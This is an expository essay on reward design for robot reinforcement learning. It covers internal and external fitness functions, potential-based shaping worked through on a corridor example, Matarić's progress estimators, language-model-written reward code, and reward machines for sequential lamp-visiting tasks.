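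The second dimension, from external to internal, describes whether the robot itself can measure the quantity. Rule A is behavioural and external. A rule that rewards a rising light reading is internal, though it is also based on an effect of behaviour. Floreano and Urzelai generally prefer fitness functions that are behavioural and internal.

Floreano and Urzelai object to external measures partly because of their cost. They also argue that designers who use such measures are tempted to impose an onlooker's idea of how the robot should behave. Their main example is a pair of robots, a predator and a faster prey. An earlier simulation by Cliff and Miller had scored both by the distance between them. Floreano and Urzelai instead used time, measured by clocks on the robots. The prey scored better the longer it stayed uncaught, and the predator scored better the sooner it made a catch. When they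 repeated the experiment in simulation and also scored the best robots by distance, almost all the prey did as well as before, but all the predators did very badly. Constant pursuit would usually have failed against the faster prey, so the predators used other strategies, such as waiting beside a wall or attacking only when the prey was moving in a favourable direction.

The experiment is good evidence against rewarding pursuit, but weaker evidence against external measurement. If an overhead camera had timed the catch, the predators could still have waited by the wall. If the predator had carried a good distance sensor, a reward for closing the gap would have been internal and just as misguided. Floreano and Urzelai say that internal functions don't always leave the robot more freedom. The lesson for rule A is that getting closer is a means of reaching the lamp. If a table is in the way,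 the robot has to move away from the lamp to get there, and rule A punishes the detour.

The third dimension, from explicit to implicit, is roughly the number of separate demands the designer puts into the function. With more demands, the designer has to decide how to weight them and whether to add or multiply them. A robot that starts with random movements may also be unable to satisfy enough of the demands to make any progress.

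Floreano and Urzelai compare two imaginary fitness functions for a walking robot:

f₁ = 2a + bd

f₂ = c + d

In these formulas, *a* scores the rhythm of the leg controller, *b* is the distance covered, *c* is the current sent to the motors, and *d* is the signal from a bump sensor under the belly, which is high when the belly is off the floor. The first function can produce efficient walking, but it requires knowing the right rhythm and using outside equipment to measure distance. The second needs neither, and the researchers consider it portable to a range of robots, though they admit it may well produce robots that dance without travelling anywhere.

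The second function needs no tape measure, but it leaves out distance, which is a serious drawback if the designer wants the robot to go somewhere, because distance is then the target behaviour. The function is also less portable than it seems, since a new body needs a belly sensor, and a heavier body may draw more current for the same movement. An onboard signal is a good choice only if it still tracks the target behaviour closely. For the lamp task, the rising light reading does this fairly well and still works after all three changes in the table, although the robot can raise it a little by turning to face the lamp without moving closer.

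For Dorigo and Colombetti too, a reinforcement program could judge behaviour through the robot's own sensors and didn't need outside instruments. The paper they wrote with Urzelai and Floreano, which appeared in a preliminary version in 1998, based its reinforcements strictly on sensory information local to each part of the controller.

### What "internal reward" can include

Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2018), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, distinguish internal from external rewards by the variables each may use. They describe an agent with four variables at each moment: the controller's state C, the signals to its motors A, its sensor signals S and the world W, which includes the robot's own body. An external reward function may use any of the four, especially W, while an internal one may use only S, A and C.

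By this definition, rules A and C are external because both use the camera. Rules B and D are internal, although B reads a light sensor and D reads the controller. B and D failed for different reasons in the table, so a designer can't tell just from the label "internal" whether a reward would still work if the controller changed.

Zahedi and colleagues also want an internal reward to be independent of any task. Their candidate is predictive information, which measures how much the current sensor reading says about the next one:

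I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the readings are varied, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that remains about the next reading once the current one is known. The agent therefore gets the most reward when its readings are varied but each can be predicted from the one before.

Rewarding predictive information can conflict with the target behaviour. Once the light-seeking robot has parked at the lamp, its readings stay the same, both terms are 0, and it earns nothing for finishing the task. Zahedi and colleagues chose one of their experiments because it involved this kind of conflict. A cart had to swing a pole upright and keep it balanced near the middle of a track, which requires steady readings. The external reward was 2 minus the cart's distance from the centre whenever the pole was within 5 degrees of vertical,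 and 0 otherwise. From this and two other experiments, they concluded that simply adding predictive information to an external reward is not generally advisable. In hard tasks it could speed up learning greatly, but the final performance was worse. The result shows that a signal can be easy to compute on the robot and still lead it away from the task, though it doesn't count against a task-specific onboard reward such as a rising light reading.

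### Rewards that exist only in a simulator

Simulation removes the difficulty of outside measurement, because the program can look up any quantity in the simulated world. But simulation can also change what the score measures. In the gripper experiment, robots in the early generations pushed the objects against the walls and could no longer pick them up, so someone would have had to keep putting the objects back. Urzelai and colleagues instead recorded the sensor readings that a real object produced at various positions around the robot, and replayed them during training as "virtual objects".

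Training could then continue without help, but the scores became too high. In a trial of 300 actions, the best robots could collect at most five real objects, for a fitness of about 8. Training scores could go higher because virtual objects appeared at random, regardless of the robot's path, and never ran out. When Urzelai and colleagues tested the best robot with eight real objects, it carried five out of the arena.

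Engineers now often train walking robots almost entirely in physics simulators, where the reward commonly uses information that the real robot will not have, such as the body's exact speed, the force under each foot and the height of the ground. Engineers call this privileged information. The reward function uses it to judge each step, while the controller receives only readings like those from the real robot's joint and motion sensors. If engineers freeze the controller before deploying the robot, nobody has to measure the privileged values in the real world, because the robot needs the reward only during training.

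For the lamp task, the simulator would supply the distance for rule A, and the controller would receive only the two light readings. The finished robot could then search for lamps in rooms with no camera. But if its sensors later became dusty and it had to learn again, the distance that rule A needs would be unavailable. This is why Floreano and Urzelai advise against external fitness functions when a robot's evolution will start in simulation and continue on the physical machine.

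A simulator can also base rewards on differences that the robot cannot detect. Suppose a screen hides the lamp, and both light sensors read 0 on either side of the room. Rule A gives +1 for driving forward if the lamp is ahead and −1 if it is behind. A controller that uses only the current readings will therefore be rewarded at some times and penalised at others for the same move with the same readings. Floreano and Urzelai raise a similar objection, that external measures may demand behaviour too difficult for the robot's sensors or controller. The designer can give the robot a better sensor or a memory, or reward it for searching until it finds some light.

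If the robot must keep learning after it leaves the simulator, the designer can compute two rewards during simulated training, one from the true distance and one from increases in the light reading. The robot learns from the first, and the program records every step on which the two disagree. Many of the disagreements may come from turns on the spot, which change the light reading but not the distance. If so, the designer can make the light-based rule ignore such turns and check the revised rule against the true distance while the simulator can still provide it.

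## Writing the rewards so that they teach the whole behaviour

The designer still has to turn a quantity that passes the replacement test, such as the distance to the lamp, into a series of rewards. This means deciding how often to give rewards, whether to give them for reaching the lamp or for getting closer to it, and whether to write one program for the whole task or one for each part. A bad choice can let the robot collect high rewards without doing the task, even if every measurement is correct.

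### Reward at every step or only at the end

The simplest program gives a reward of 10 when the robot reaches the lamp and 0 at every other step. It fits the target behaviour well, because the robot can't earn anything without reaching the lamp. But a robot that starts with random moves may take a long time to earn its first reward.

Suppose the lamp stands at one end of a corridor 10 steps long, and the robot starts in the middle. Every move takes it one step towards or away from the lamp, except at the far end, where it can only move towards it. If it chooses at random, it needs 75 moves on average to reach the lamp. About 40 of them bring it closer and 35 take it further away, but the robot is rewarded only after the last move. The credit assignment problem is to work out which of the 75 moves deserve credit for that reward.

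Learning algorithms handle this by passing credit backwards. Holland's classifier systems do so with a procedure called the "bucket brigade". Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state. After every move, it corrects the estimate for that move using the reward just received and its best estimate for the next state. In the corridor, the first arrival raises only the estimate for the final move. On a later run, the estimate for the move before it rises too, because that move leads to a position with a good estimate. The information spreads back by roughly one position per run. That is quick enough for a distance of 5 steps, but in a large warehouse a robot moving at random might never find the lamp.

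A program that judges every move gives the agent feedback without the wait, and it can also include a reward at the end. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) studied Q-learning with the usual delayed reward for reaching the goal, plus immediate "training reinforcements" from a trainer who could judge whether a move would help the agent reach it. They hypothesized that this help would make Q-learning much faster. But the learner adds the two kinds of reward together, so rewards that the designer meant only as help can outweigh the reward for the task.

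### Rewarding progress in the corridor

The corridor shows how this can happen. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and let each run, or episode, end when the robot reaches the lamp. The designer leaves out the lamp reward for now and gives +1 for each step towards the lamp and 0 for each step away. A robot that drives straight there collects

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 4.10

A robot that takes one step forward and one step back for ever collects 1 on every second move:

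1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The agent therefore gets more reward by never arriving. The policy with the highest return, 6.55, is to drive to within one step of the lamp and go back and forth there. A reward of 4 for reaching the lamp would make arriving the better choice, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the reward would have to be about 49.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent ended up riding in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

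The obvious repair is to give −1 for each step away, as rule A did in the comparison of reward rules. The straight path is still worth 4.10, but going back and forth is now worth only

1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 1 / (1 + 0.9) = 0.53

Shalizi remarks that rewards and punishments together work better than rewards alone. But fixed values of +1 and −1 are safe here only because every move has the same length. Suppose the robot can also reverse three steps in a single move. It can then take three short steps forward, earning +1 for each, and undo them all for a single −1. Repeating this forever is worth 5.76, again more than driving to the lamp. To prevent this, the program must subtract as much for a retreat as it gave for the progress the retreat undoes.

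Another mistake is to reward the robot for being close rather than for getting closer. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts "direct" shaping, which rewards the quality of the current state, with shaping that rewards improvement. In the corridor, a direct rule might give 5 minus the distance after each move. Driving straight to the lamp would then earn a total of 11.43. A robot able to stand still could stop one step short and receive 4 at every step from then on, for a total of 34.39.

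### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to reward progress that removes all these loopholes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. After a move from *s* to *s′*, the program adds the following shaping reward to the reward for the task:

F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

In the corridor, the potential can be minus the distance to the lamp. It is then −5 at the start and 0 at the lamp. With γ at 0.9, a move from distance *d* to distance *d′* earns *d* − 0.9*d′*. The first step towards the lamp earns 5 − 3.6, or 1.4, and the next four earn 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. The straight path is worth

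1.4 + 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.81 × 1.2 + 0.729 × 1.1 + 0.6561 × 1 = 5

A step back from 4 to 5 earns 4 − 4.5, or −0.5. One step forward and one step back are therefore worth 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.95, and each repetition counts 0.81 times as much as the one before:

0.95 / (1 − 0.81) = 5

The totals agree because nearly all the potentials cancel. The first shaping reward contains +0.9Φ(*s₁*), where *s₁* is the robot's position after one move. The second contains −Φ(*s₁*), which is multiplied by 0.9 because it comes one step later, so the two terms cancel. The same happens at later positions, leaving only −Φ at the start, which is 5, and a final term that is 0 at the lamp and shrinks towards 0 on an endless path.

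Shaping therefore adds 5 whatever the robot does, so only the lamp reward gives the learner a reason to reach the lamp. A lamp reward of 10 on the fifth step is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.56.

| Reward rule | Straight to the lamp | Back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for approach, 0 for retreat | 4.10 | 5.26 |
| +1 for approach, −1 for retreat | 4.10 | 0.53 |
| Shaping alone | 5 | 5 |
| Lamp reward of 10 alone | 6.56 | 0 |
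| Shaping and lamp reward of 10 | 11.56 | 5 |

The straight path earns 6.56 more with or without shaping. Shaping lets the learner find this out sooner, because even the first move towards the lamp now earns more than a move away from it.

Shaping also handles the detours that rule A penalizes. Suppose a barrier forces the robot to back away 10 steps before it can drive the 15 steps to the lamp. With +1 for each step toward the lamp, −1 for each step away, and a lamp reward of 10, the whole trip is worth −2.95, less than the 0 the robot gets for standing still. With shaping and the same lamp reward, the trip is worth 5.80 and standing still is worth 5. The trip is now the better choice, though only by a small margin because the lamp reward comes so late.

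### What the theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with potential-based shaping if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds for tasks in general, including those in which a move has random results.

The proof, as Klassen sets it out, uses Q\*(*s*, *a*), the largest total reward that the agent can expect after doing *a* in *s*. For the best policy, this total equals the expected next reward plus the discounted best total from the state that follows:

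Q\*(*s*, *a*) = E[R + γ max Q\*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here E stands for the average over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action *a′*. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(*s′*) inside the brackets, gives

Q\*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[R + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) + γ max (Q\*(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s′*))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the task reward plus the shaping reward. The equation therefore has the same form as the first one, with the shaped reward in place of R and Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*, so Q\* − Φ gives the best totals for the shaped task. Since Φ(*s*) doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it changes the totals for all actions in a state by the same amount and doesn't change which action is best. The same identity holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

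Ng and colleagues also showed that any shaping reward that doesn't come from a potential changes the best policy for some combination of dynamics and task reward. A designer who knows nothing about the dynamics can therefore safely use only shaping rewards that come from a potential.

The guarantee depends on several conditions that are easy to miss. The program has to use the same discount factor as the learner, or the potentials no longer cancel. The potential at the end of an episode also has to be 0. Suppose the designer measures distance from a wall 20 steps behind the lamp, so that the potential is −25 at the start and −20 at the lamp. Going back and forth forever is worth 25. Driving to the lamp is worth only 19.75, even with the lamp reward of 10, because the last potential does not cancel. Setting the potential at the lamp to 0 raises the value of that path to 31.56.

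Without discounting (γ = 1), Klassen also requires every policy to eventually end the episode. The corridor would not meet this requirement, since a robot that goes back and forth never finishes.

The learner must also add up future rewards. The neural network of Urzelai and colleagues did not, because it learned only from the feedback on each move. If such a robot turned on the spot 5 steps from the lamp, the formula would give 5 − 4.5, or +0.5, making the network more likely to turn on the spot again. A plain reward of *d* − *d′*, the reduction in the robot's distance from the lamp, suits that learner better because it gives 0 when that distance stays the same.

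An inaccurate potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. The ideal potential would be the best total reward obtainable from each state. In the corridor with a lamp reward of 10, every correct move would then earn 0 and a step back from the starting point would earn -1.25, so the learner would only need to look one move ahead. But a designer who knew those totals would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess.

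Ng and colleagues tested such guesses on a grid where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. Each step cost 1, and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated that each step would make about 0.8 units of progress, and set the potential to minus the number of squares left, divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. There the potential was

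Φ = −((5 − *n* − 0.5) / 5) × *t*

where *n* is the number of flags collected and *t* is a rough estimate of the steps needed for the whole trip. If *t* is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. This is a useful pattern for tasks with stages, since the designer only needs to know which stage the agent has reached.

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the gain in speed through the "reward horizon", roughly the number of decisions a learner has to make before the rewards accurately reflect how good those decisions were. In the corridor, the horizon from the start is 5 moves with the lamp reward alone and 1 move with shaping by distance.

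### Progress estimators on real robots

Rewards for visible progress had already worked on physical robots, without a theorem to justify them. Matarić (1994), in *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, trained up to four wheeled robots to collect pucks and carry them to a home area. Each robot started with four ready-made behaviours: wandering safely, moving away from other robots, going home and resting. It had to learn which one to use in each of 16 conditions, defined by four yes-or-no facts: whether it held a puck, was at home, was near another robot, and was in night-time by its clock.

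Some rewards followed single events. A robot got a positive reward for picking up a puck, dropping one at home or waking up at home when the night ended. It got a negative reward for dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else.

Matarić then added two progress estimators, which gave rewards while a behaviour was still under way. When a robot held a puck, the first rewarded it for getting closer to home and penalised it for moving further away. When another robot was near, the second rewarded an increase in the distance between the two. If a robot made no progress for a set time, it switched to another behaviour.

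The estimators also reduce the effect of lucky accidents. A robot wandering with a puck may happen to enter the home area, and the reward for delivering the puck then goes to wandering. With the first estimator, going home earns small rewards all the way, which over time outweigh the reward from an occasional accident.

Matarić compared three reward schemes, with 20 trials of 15 minutes for each, and measured how much of the correct policy the robots had learned:

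| Rewards | Share of the correct policy learned |
|---|---|
| Only for delivering a puck | At most 1/3 |
| For several events | At least 1/2 |
| For several events and for progress | At least 2/3 |

The first two rows are hard to compare because the robots in the first used Q-learning, while those in the other rows used a simpler algorithm that added up the rewards each behaviour had received in each condition. The last two rows share an algorithm, so they are better evidence for progress estimators. Even there, the estimators both gave rewards and made the robots abandon behaviours that were making no progress, and Matarić credits part of the gain to the extra exploration. Matarić had also worked out the "correct" policy by hand, although separate tests had found it better than the alternatives.

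Matarić's robots worked out their positions from radio and ultrasound signals, and delays often made the estimates wrong. The robots still learned quickly what to do while carrying a puck, which suggests that learning can tolerate some measurement error. They were slower to learn how to find pucks, for which Matarić had no direct measure of progress.

The estimators used fixed rewards and punishments, so a learner that planned ahead might have found a loop that kept collecting reward, as in the corridor. Matarić's second algorithm only recorded how well each behaviour had been rewarded so far and did not plan ahead, much like a learner with a discount factor of 0. For such a learner, even the rule of +1 for approach and 0 for retreat is safe in the corridor, because approaching always brings more reward on the next move. The designer therefore needs to know how far ahead the learner looks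 before deciding whether a simple progress reward will work.

### One program or several

Matarić's robots only had to learn when to use behaviours that already worked. When a robot has to learn the behaviours too, the designer can train everything at once, or train each behaviour separately and then train the robot to coordinate them.

Shalizi gives the example of a robot that chases lights but runs for shelter when it hears a loud noise. Some invented numbers show how much the second option can save in this case. Suppose the two light sensors have 10 levels each, a third sensor reports which of four directions the shelter is in, and a microphone reports noise or silence. That gives 10 × 10 × 4 × 2 = 800 possible situations. With four moves available in each, a single controller has 3,200 combinations of situation and move to evaluate.

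A module for chasing needs only the light readings, so it has 100 situations and 400 combinations. The module for running to shelter needs only the shelter's direction, so it has 16 combinations. A third module, the coordinator, decides which of the other two drives the wheels, and it has 4 combinations if it receives only the microphone's signal. The total is 420, less than a seventh of the single controller's 3,200. Each extra sensor that only one module needs would increase the saving, because it would multiply the situations for the single controller but not for the other modules.

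The training could go as follows:

1. With no noise, the program trains the chasing module and gives +1 when the distance to the lamp shrinks and −1 when it grows.
2. With the noise on, it trains the shelter module in the same way, using the distance to the shelter.
3. The engineer switches off learning in both modules, and the program trains the coordinator.

Freezing the first two modules before the last stage matters because the coordinator would often be punished for correctly choosing the shelter module if that module still drove the wrong way half the time.

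The coordinator's rewards are the hardest to write. The program could check which module is driving and give +1 for the shelter module during noise or the chasing module in silence. These rewards would always be correct, but they depend on a controller-internal variable and so fail the replacement test. The program could instead watch the robot and reward movement towards the shelter during noise and towards the lamp in silence. But if the lamp and the shelter are on the same side, a robot that chases the light during noise also gets closer to the shelter, and the coordinator receives +1 for the wrong choice. The designer can avoid this by placing them on opposite sides of the room during the third stage. Tasks that require memory can produce ambiguous situations that rearranging the room cannot remove.

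Training by parts therefore partly departs from the rule of judging the agent only from outside. The program can still judge behaviour using only a distance measurement and a microphone, but it has to send each reward to the right module, so it depends on how the controller is divided. The designer can reduce this dependence by first writing one rule for the whole task, which rewards getting closer to the lamp in silence and closer to the shelter during noise. The first two modules are then each trained with one half of this rule. If an engineer later installs an undivided controller, the complete rule can still train it, though probably more slowly.

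The evidence supports fitting the training to the controller. In their 1994 article, Dorigo and Colombetti compared controllers with different structures and training methods, and got the best results when both matched the structure of the target behaviour. According to Shalizi, they found in their book that training by parts worked better for controllers made of several classifier systems, while training everything together worked better for undivided ones. He also notes that the book gives no quantitative explanation for this. Dorigo and Colombetti advise designers to divide complex behaviours as far as possible, partly because people can then still understand some of what the finished robot does. Shalizi adds that engineers could reuse a trained module in other robots.

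Urzelai and colleagues point out that the designer has to choose between the two strategies in advance. In their experiments, they trained the whole target behaviour at once, even though their controller had modules. Immediate rewards guided the learning inside a module, and artificial evolution set the connections between modules by scoring complete controllers. This avoids having to judge each of a coordinator's decisions, but evolution needs a great many trials.

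### Reward code written by language models

These choices take time and skill, and researchers now often have a language model write the reward function. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) describes two systems that do this. Text2Reward takes a goal in ordinary language and a compact description of the environment, and produces a program that gives frequent, shaped rewards. A person can then describe how the trained agent fails, and the model revises the code.

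Eureka automates the revision. It gives the language model the environment's source code and prompts it for several candidate reward functions. After training with these, it summarises the results for the model, which writes an improved set. According to the tutorial, Eureka's rewards beat human-designed ones in 24 of 29 tasks and could teach a simulated hand to spin a pen. The process still needs human judgement, because somebody has to define success before the system can compare candidates.

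According to the tutorial, one advantage is that the output is ordinary code, which a person can inspect and debug. A reviewer can see, for instance, whether a reward function uses the distance to an object or only the command sent to a motor. The instructions to the model can also steer it towards variables outside the network being trained. *MLREF* (2026), a method that reuses parts of earlier reward functions, tells the model to act as a "reward engineer" and to use helpful variables from the environment as inputs. Code written this way can compute rewards without reading the network's internal states.

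A more recent method combines division into parts with potential-based shaping. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, give a language model a description of the task, the surroundings and the variables that make up the state. The model replies with Python code that contains three things:

- a list of subtasks in a fixed form, such as "Move to object" and "Grasp object"
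- a function that works out from the current state which subtask the robot is on
- a function Φ(*s*) that measures progress through the whole task

The reward at each step is γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), plus a bonus if the robot has completed the task. Ordinary code tracks the current subtask, so the method doesn't have to call the language model at every step.

Suppose each finished subtask counts as 1 and γ is 0.99. A robot that grasps an object, moving from 1 to 2, earns 0.98. If it drops the object and falls back to 1, it loses 1.01. It therefore can't gain reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the object, as it could if the program gave a bonus for every grasp.

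Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms, with five training runs per experiment. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o wrote the code. They report success rates near 100 percent on two difficult tasks, one of which was to lift a peg upright, compared with less than 15 percent for the other methods they tested, including one based on Text2Reward. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the robot's policy also received a description of its current subtask. Because these were simulations, the progress function could use exact values that a real robot might not be able to measure.

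The theorem is especially useful when a language model writes the code. If the model writes only the potential, a mistake may slow learning but leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas a mistake anywhere in a full reward function, which is what the model writes in Text2Reward, can make the wrong behaviour earn the most reward. A reviewer can check fairly quickly that the potential depends only on the current state, that it becomes 0 when the episode ends, and that the program and the learner use the same discount factor. The test for success needs a more careful review, because if it accepts a peg that is leaning against a wall, potential-based shaping will help the robot learn to lean the peg there.

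## Training sequences when behaviour is ambiguous

Two successive distances are enough to judge a robot that only has to reach a lamp, but not one that has to do things in order. Suppose the light-seeking robot now runs on a straight track, with lamp A at one end and lamp B ten steps away at the other. It must visit A, then B, then A again, and so on. Each move takes it one step towards A or B. One sensor measures the light from A and the other the light from B, so the readings depend only on the robot's position.

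An observer sees the robot step from the midpoint between A and B towards B. The move is right if the robot last visited A, but wrong if it last visited B and turned back halfway. The position, readings and move are the same in both cases. Colombetti and Dorigo (1994) call this an ambiguous situation.

### Pseudosequences and proper sequences

Colombetti and Dorigo distinguish two kinds of sequence. In a pseudosequence, the agent can select every action from its current sensory stimuli. In a proper sequence, it also needs some internal state. A purely reactive controller, which keeps no such state, can learn only pseudosequences.

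The same sequence of movements may or may not require memory. If lamp A goes out when the robot reaches it and lamp B comes on, the robot only has to approach whichever lamp is lit. As Shalizi explains, a controller without memory can perform a series of actions if each one changes the surroundings enough to cue the next. If both lamps stay on, the robot gets the same readings at the midpoint whichever way it is going, so it needs at least one bit of memory. On an open floor it might manage without that bit, because the lamp in front of it would usually be the one it was heading for, but this would stop working if somebody turned the robot round.

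The Milan group's classifier systems had no memory in their basic form. Most of the experiments in Dorigo and Colombetti's *Robot shaping* dealt with simple reactive behaviour, though one used a simple, general memory mechanism.

The robot can't learn the two-lamp task from a reward that doesn't depend on the order of visits. If the program gives 1 for every arrival at a lamp, the robot does best by repeatedly stepping away from A and back, which earns a reward every second move instead of every tenth. The reward has to depend on which lamp the robot visited last, so the program needs a way to determine that.

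### A reward machine for the two lamps

The most direct solution is for the program to keep its own record. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, do this with a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when certain events occur. A reward machine has five parts:

- U, a finite set of states
- u₀, the state in which it starts
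- F, a set of terminal states that end the task, which may be empty
- δᵤ, a function that gives the next state from the current state and the latest events
- δᵣ, a function that determines the reward in each state

A separate labelling function turns each of the agent's moves into a list of the events that just occurred. For the two lamps, the events are "robot at A" and "robot at B", which an overhead camera can detect. The machine has two states, "A next" and "B next", and starts in "A next". F is empty because the task never ends.

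| Machine's state | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A next | Robot at A | 1 | B next |
| A next | Anything else | 0 | A next |
| B next | Robot at B | 1 | A next |
| B next | Anything else | 0 | B next |

If the robot goes to A, heads towards B, turns back at the midpoint, returns to A and then goes to B, it earns 1 for first reaching A, 0 for returning there and 1 for reaching B. Moving back and forth near A earns nothing after the first visit.

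This version still gives the robot no feedback between the lamps. Toro Icarte and colleagues also allow each state of the machine to supply a reward function instead of a single number. In "A next", the program can give +1 for a move that brings the robot closer to A and −1 for any other move. In "B next", it does the same for B. The step from the midpoint towards B therefore earns +1 in one state and −1 in the other. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) makes the general point that a reward machine can assign different rewards to the same interaction with the environment, depending on which state is active.

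Potential-based shaping needs more care here because it can penalize the robot for reaching a lamp. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the next lamp and the discount factor is 0.9. When the robot takes the last step to A, its next lamp becomes B, so the potential falls from −1 to −10. The shaping reward for arriving is 0.9 × (−10) + 1, or −8. A learner that adds up future rewards still has the same best policy, but one that learns only from the latest reward would learn to avoid touching the lamp. The rewards of +1 and −1 don't have this problem, because the machine issues the reward for a move before it changes state.

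Toro Icarte and colleagues also compute potentials automatically from the machine alone. For the simple machine in the table, their method gives both states a potential of −10 because they are mirror images. The shaping reward is then +1 for every move, whatever its direction, so it gives the learner no guidance.

A reward machine's finite memory limits what it can specify. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that it can handle loops, conditions and steps the agent may do in any order, but can't count without limit. For example, a machine with enough states could require five visits to A before a visit to B, but none could require the agent to visit B exactly as many times as it has visited A if the number of visits has no upper limit.

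### The robot needs a memory too

The reward machine removes the ambiguity for the trainer but not for the robot. A controller that receives only the light readings will sometimes get +1 and sometimes −1 for the same move at the midpoint, and it cannot distinguish the two cases.

Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore give the agent the machine's state as an extra input. On the track, this turns 11 positions into 22 combinations of position and machine state, and a reactive controller can learn the right move for each one. The task is now a pseudosequence, with the machine's state as the cue. *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (Shah, 2026) uses this approach for teams. Each agent receives the states of two machines, one for the whole task and one for its own part.

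Shalizi objects to a similar arrangement, saying that letting the experimenter alter a robot's internal state "seems, frankly, like cheating". The objection matters if the robot will work somewhere without the camera and the reward machine, because it will then need a memory of its own. This could be a bit that its rules can set or a recurrent neural network, whose activity at one step feeds into the next. If the camera and the reward machine stay in place after training, the robot can go on using them. The program can reward the robot for visiting the lamps in order, however its controller stores the information.

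How easily a robot learns to use its memory may depend on when the rewards come. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) separates tasks in which the reward marks the events the agent has to remember from tasks in which it doesn't. The two-lamp machine belongs to the first group because every arrival that changes its state also earns a reward of 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues' main example belongs to the second group. Their agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Picking up the coffee changes what the agent should do next, but it earns nothing until it delivers the coffee.

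Giving an agent the machine's state doesn't guarantee that it will learn. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. The robot received a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty for using large forces. A standard learning algorithm that was given the machine's state did no better than random after 30 million steps, probably because it almost never completed a lap by chance.

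A second method used the machine to learn more from each move. After every step, it computed the reward and next state for every state the machine could have been in, and gave all the results to the learner. On the track, a step from the midpoint towards B would teach the robot that this move is right when B is next and wrong when A is next. The cheetah completed about 9 laps on average with this method.

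The third method learned a separate policy for reaching each point and managed about 6 laps. Its robot ran at full speed to each point and overshot before it could turn round, while the more successful robot had learned to slow down first. Training parts of a controller separately has the same drawback, because the best way to finish one part of a sequence depends on what comes next.

### When the program misses an event

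A reward machine is only as reliable as its event detectors. Suppose the camera misses a single frame and fails to detect that the robot has reached A, so the machine stays in "A next". A robot with its own memory correctly sets off for B, but the machine wrongly gives it −1 for each of the next ten moves. The robot then returns to A, the camera detects it, and the machine's state is correct again.

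A robot that receives the machine's state as an input would recover sooner. It could learn to stay at A until the state changed, and might lose only a move or two. But if the camera wrongly registered an arrival at B while the robot was still at the midpoint, the same robot would turn back towards A.

Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed perfect detectors, which they acknowledged is unrealistic for many real problems. They also didn't know how to learn a reward machine and its labelling function at the same time. Researchers have continued to work on both detecting events and constructing the machines. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) deals with noise. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) aims to infer the machine from records of an agent's states. *RM-VLM* (2026) aims to build one from a task description in ordinary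 language and connect it to visual input. A designer who gets a machine in one of these ways still has to check it, which takes a minute for the four lines of the two-lamp table but much longer for a task with dozens of states.

### The reinforcement sensor

Colombetti and Dorigo found that agents learned proper sequences more effectively when they and their trainer could communicate. They tested their designs in a simulated world, so their results don't show how well this communication would work with the faulty sensors and delays of a physical robot.

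Colombetti and Dorigo introduced the reinforcement sensor for communication from trainer to agent. It indicates whether the robot's last reinforcement was a reward or a punishment. Normally only the learning algorithm receives the reinforcement, but with the sensor, rules in the controller can use it as a condition. They report that rules for recovering from errors emerged as a result.

On the track, one such rule might be "if the last move earned a punishment, switch to the other lamp". Suppose the robot has a memory bit that records which lamp it is heading for. When it reaches A, the bit is still set to A, so it pushes against the end of the track. The program gives −1, the rule switches the bit to B, and the robot heads there. It makes this mistake at each lamp, so it needs 11 moves per trip instead of 10.

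The rule works well only while the program is running. If the designer switches the program off after training, no punishment arrives and the robot stays at A. During training, the robot would gain only one move in 11 by changing the bit on arrival, so it may learn this slowly or not at all.

The sensor passes on a verdict that the program must already have reached some other way, so it doesn't help the program judge an ambiguous move either. If the verdict is wrong, the robot will switch lamps when it should have kept going.

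### Signals from the agent to the trainer

In Colombetti and Dorigo's second design, the agent resolves the ambiguity by sending the trainer information that shows whether the agent's move is right or wrong. Shalizi likewise notes that a reinforcement program may have to take the robot's current state into account when it teaches a sequence.

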